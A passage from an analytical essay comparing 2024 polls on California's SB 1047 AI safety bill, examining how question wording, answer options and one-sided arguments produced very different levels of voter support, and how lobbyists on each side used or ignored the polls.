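Opponents made surprisingly little use of the poll elsewhere, relying much more on economic forecasts and on lists of companies and experts. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), released on August 21, promoted Encina's study without mentioning the poll, whose fieldwork had ended nine days earlier. The release repeated the study's miscalculation of the rise in California's capital gains tax revenue, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, as 32% instead of 132%. That revenue came from every kind of investment, and Encina acknowledged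 that AI companies had produced only part of it.

The study also cited 111,259 jobs with average pay of $215,968, but those figures were for a category covering research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, along with many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

CalChamber's floor alert to the Assembly on August 23 cited no poll either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby separate from both CalChamber and Chamber of Progress, cited no poll about SB 1047 in its letter of August 22. It did cite a survey of small businesses, in which 60% said that AI would help them. The survey has little bearing on the bill, because a business owner can believe that and still want safety tests for the largest models.

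Chamber of Progress does not appear to have published a poll on SB 1047. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, listed organizations and experts opposed to the bill and predicted that companies would flee, "taking their tax revenue with them". On August 28, the day CalChamber's poll appeared in Politico, the group announced a letter asking Newsom for a veto in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The letter's eight signatories called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". Its footnotes, as reproduced by NetChoice (2024) and in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, cite no polls, only a letter from members of Congress, a science news report, a CalMatters article and an analysis by Context Fund, one of the signatories.

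Two days later SIIA and CTA (2024), both technology trade associations, began their own veto letter by saying that the signatories represented "thousands of companies". That is evidence of opposition within an industry, which a governor might reasonably care about, but not evidence of what voters think.

According to Lovely, some opponents dismissed the supporters' polls as biased, and prominent critics said that "literally no one wants this". But in CalChamber's own poll, 28% of respondents supported the bill after reading three arguments against it and none in its favor. When Newsom vetoed the bill, CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked him in a statement (CalChamber, 2024). She asked that future laws draw on "people with deep expertise in this emerging field", and did not claim that voters agreed with CalChamber.

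## The jointly written poll and what wording explains

By September 2024 each camp had a reason to dismiss the other's polls. Supporters could say that Bold Decision had described a bill that barely resembled SB 1047, and opponents could say that voters had backed only a flattering description of the bill. Another poll by either side alone would not have settled this, so it was useful that Daniel Colson of AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI said only that the project followed "criticism of past public opinion research".

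### A critic helps write the questions

Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and wrote the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. He had opposed the bill for months. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in April, Ball (2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". He thought it very hard to promise that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool. He also called some of the bill's scenarios, such as models escaping from data centers, "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

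Wiener dropped the perjury penalty in August, but Ball's main objections remained. After the veto, he said on the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enabled" would mean in practice. He also could not see how developers could release open-source models under such a law three or four years later, because they cannot monitor how others use a model once anyone can download it.

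Ball therefore had no obvious reason to let AIPI weaken the case against the bill. But he was only one critic, and AIPI slightly exaggerated when it called the poll a partnership "between opposing sides of the debate". AIPI named no company or trade association as a participant, and it ran the survey and announced the results itself.

In its July question, AIPI (2024) described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The joint poll's main question described safety protocols, audits, certification of compliance, lawsuits by the Attorney General and "a new state board to regulate these AI models". This made the bill sound more bureaucratic than it had in July, and perhaps slightly more bureaucratic than it was, given the state's limited role.

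The opponents' case changed most. It no longer included the accusation of "fear mongering" or the warning that companies would leave California. Instead, respondents read that the bill might concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and research into safer systems. The supporters' case, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, stayed nearly the same.

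The new question still favored the bill in two ways. It gave the full title, which contains the words "Safe and Secure Innovation", and it put the supporters' argument last, whereas the July question had ended with the opponents' argument. But it did not mention that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, a fact that would probably have reassured people worried about small companies. Brookings listed the range of developers covered among the points that opponents had misrepresented.

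### What the joint poll found

AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online on September 13 and 14, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. They supported it by 62% to 25%, with 68% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 53% of Republicans in favor. The margin of error was 3.5 points on each share, or about 6 points on the 37-point net support.

AIPI's early-August poll had found net support of 40, so a critic's help with the wording made almost no difference to the main result. This is the best evidence that the wording of AIPI's earlier questions had not created the majority.

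The help did seem to matter when AIPI asked voters whose arguments they agreed with more. The share siding with the opponents rose from 16% in both July and early August to 28% in the joint poll, while the share siding with the supporters fell from 70% in early August to 54%. Respondents now read that the bill could concentrate power, that AI laws should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. Some opinions may have shifted in the month between the polls, but a likelier explanation is that AIPI had previously given people a weak version of the opponents' case.

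A third question named prominent people and groups on each side. The supporters included most of the Legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the state council of SEIU. The critics included Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organizations, and many startups and investors. Respondents also read that the bill was vague and burdensome and might hurt startups, which was closer to CalChamber's argument than anything in the main question. 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the critics, while 19% were unsure.

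The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The arguments in the joint poll may well have persuaded some people, since the opponents' share rose at each step, from 25% to 28% to 33%. In AIPI's July poll, by contrast, that share had fallen from 20% on the first question to 14% on a possible veto. But the shrinking lead is not enough to conclude that people turned against the bill as they learned more about it, or that a longer campaign would have erased the lead.

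But the three questions measured different things. Someone can support a bill and still find its critics more persuasive on some points, or trust them more than its supporters. The names also brought in party loyalty, because learning that Pelosi opposed the bill and Musk supported it gave Democrats a reason for doubt that had little to do with AI. Between the second question and the third, the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans.

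To measure persuasion properly, AIPI would have needed to repeat the first question at the end and, ideally, compare the answers with those of similar people who had not read the arguments. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used such control groups in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law. That law covers algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so the project provides little evidence about SB 1047, but its design would have suited a test of whether the arguments changed people's views on the bill.

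The joint poll also asked whether people worried more about bad actors misusing AI or about the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed models. Misuse was the greater worry for 54%, and concentration of power for 31%. This suggests that Ball's main argument was not the one most likely to win over the public. Some of the 31% might have supported the bill because they distrusted large technology companies. A campaign consultant would probably have argued about jobs instead, as CalChamber did, but the main question did not test that argument.

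AIPI's headline said 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. That was true of the first question, but on the third the ratio was about 1.5. Astral Codex Ten likewise gave only the 62–25 result and described it as the product of an "adversarial collaboration" to find a fair wording. It then said the bill had passed the Legislature "based on considerations like these". The joint poll cannot have been one of those considerations, because AIPI conducted it two weeks after the final vote.

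Ball remained opposed to the bill. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted after the veto, he urged its supporters not to join unions and other critics of technology in a broad movement against AI. He conceded that "public sentiment about AI" might make this the easiest path. He evidently thought that many people were wary of AI, but this does not mean he thought they had considered SB 1047 and liked it.

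### The polls compared

| Poll in 2024 | Description of the bill | Arguments for | Arguments against | Answer options | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | Safety tests; liability for catastrophic harm if developers took too few precautions | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Support, oppose, not sure | +39 |
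| AIPI, August 4–5 | Apparently much the same as in July | As in July | Apparently as in July | Support or oppose; 10% took neither side | +40 |
| Rosenblatt for Bold Decision, August 9–12 | New state agency; large fines for startups that ignore "state bureaucrats" | None | Companies, investment and jobs leaving | Five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle | −18 |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | Safety tests; safeguards against disasters; enforcement by the Attorney General | None beyond the description | None | Four-point scale plus "not sure" | +66 |
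| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | Safety protocols, audits, certification, new state board, lawsuits by the Attorney General | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | Support or oppose; 13% took neither side | +37 |

The last two polls overlapped by a day, yet their results differ by 29 points. YouGov surveyed the whole country, but that probably made little difference, because Binder had found 77% support in California with almost the same text. The main difference is that YouGov's respondents read no argument against the bill. Opponents were right that one-sided descriptions inflated the supporters' highest figures. Even so, the joint poll's result is much closer to YouGov's than to Bold Decision's, which is 55 points lower.

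### Fifty-eight points in a week

The starkest contrast is between AIPI's early-August poll, which found net support of +40, and Bold Decision's, which found −18, a gap of 58 points. The polls were four days apart, and both came before Wiener's amendments of August 15, so the bill had not changed between them.

Chance cannot explain this. If f is the share in favor and o the share opposed, the margin of error on net support is 1.96 × √((f + o − (f − o)²)/n). AIPI's weighting made its 1,000 respondents about as informative as a simple random sample of 400, so its margin on net support was about 8.4 points. Bold Decision's margin was 5.2 points if weighting did not reduce its precision. The margin on the difference between the two polls is then √(8.4² + 5.2²), or about 10 points. It would be about 12 points if weighting reduced Bold Decision's precision as much as AIPI's.

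The choice of respondents does not explain much either. Bold Decision surveyed likely voters, while AIPI described its sample only as California voters. But the joint poll and the September university poll also covered likely voters, and they found leads of 37 and 42 points. AIPI and Bold Decision both recruited online, so any bias common to online panels would have pushed their results in the same direction.

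The answer options differed more. Bold Decision offered "neutral", and 26% chose it, whereas only 10% of AIPI's respondents took neither side. If Bold Decision had removed the option and all of those people had supported the bill, it would have led 54% to 46%. That 8-point lead is still 32 points smaller than AIPI's. In practice, many of them would have opposed the bill. If they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the bill's deficit would have grown to about 24 points.

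The remaining explanation is what respondents read in the question and before it. Bold Decision's introduction about 11 million new jobs probably lowered support somewhat, whereas AIPI, at least in July, asked about the bill first.

The two questions shared few facts, and AIPI gave both sides' arguments while Bold Decision gave only the opponents'. The effects of these two differences are hard to separate because Bold Decision's "facts" were arguments against the bill. The description of the bill probably mattered most, because people who read only about fines for startups had little reason to support it.

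A pollster could separate the causes with a split-sample experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. One group might read AIPI's description and another Bold Decision's, both without arguments. Two more groups might read the same descriptions followed by both sides' arguments. Half of each group would see the jobs figure first. Because the groups are random, any large difference between their answers must come from the text. Neither AIPI nor Bold Decision reported such an experiment on SB 1047.

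Research on other subjects shows that wording can produce a gap this large. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center found that Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq by 68% to 25%. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favor and 48% opposed. Mentioning casualties lowered net support by 48 points, even though the subject had dominated the news for months. Most Californians knew far less about SB 1047, so they had even less information to rely on beyond the pollster's wording.

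The Iraq example also shows that both versions of a question can be informative. Casualties were a real cost of war, and a voter who supported the war only when nobody mentioned them did not support it very firmly. Some of the costs that opponents of SB 1047 predicted might have been real too. But Bold Decision left out the bill's benefits, so its result cannot show how voters would have weighed the two.

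### Who should regulate AI

The same polls seem to contradict each other on whether California should regulate AI. In July, 57% of respondents told AIPI that California should lead on regulating AI, and 16% disagreed. A month later, Bold Decision found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

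AIPI's July question asked whether California should lead or should "avoid harsh regulations on AI" so that companies could thrive, according to tables from the Future of Life Institute. It did not offer federal regulation as an alternative, so a person who wanted strict federal rules had no suitable answer. The word "harsh" also made the second option less appealing, though only 38% of Republicans said California should lead, compared with 71% of Democrats.

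Bold Decision did ask directly about the level of government. The question was neutrally worded but not neutrally placed, because respondents had just read that a state law might drive away jobs. Rosenblatt took the answers as a sign of "serious concerns about state driven regulation", but people can prefer national rules simply because AI companies operate nationwide. The question also did not cover what should happen if Congress failed to act, which was the situation California faced in 2024.

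The joint poll included that condition, and also gave the opposing argument that state laws would create a confusing patchwork and deter innovation. Its result is compatible with Bold Decision's, because many people may prefer federal regulation but still want California to act when there is none. If the two samples are comparable, about 17% of voters fall into this group, which is the difference between the 51% who preferred the federal level and the 34% who would leave AI to Washington even if it did nothing. This estimate is rough because the wording and order of the questions also differed.

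Ball himself preferred federal rules. He argued on the podcast that members of Congress had good reason to comment on SB 1047, because it would have applied to nearly every major AI company in the country. Kevin Frazier, a law professor also on the podcast, sympathized with the worry about a patchwork of state laws but said that opponents who wanted Congress to handle the matter should now get it to act.

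In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that Americans of both parties strongly opposed the ban. The organization was campaigning against the ban, which it called "reckless", so its poll deserves the same caution as AIPI's. But the result is consistent with the joint poll's, since people who prefer federal rules can still object to a federal law that stops states from making their own.
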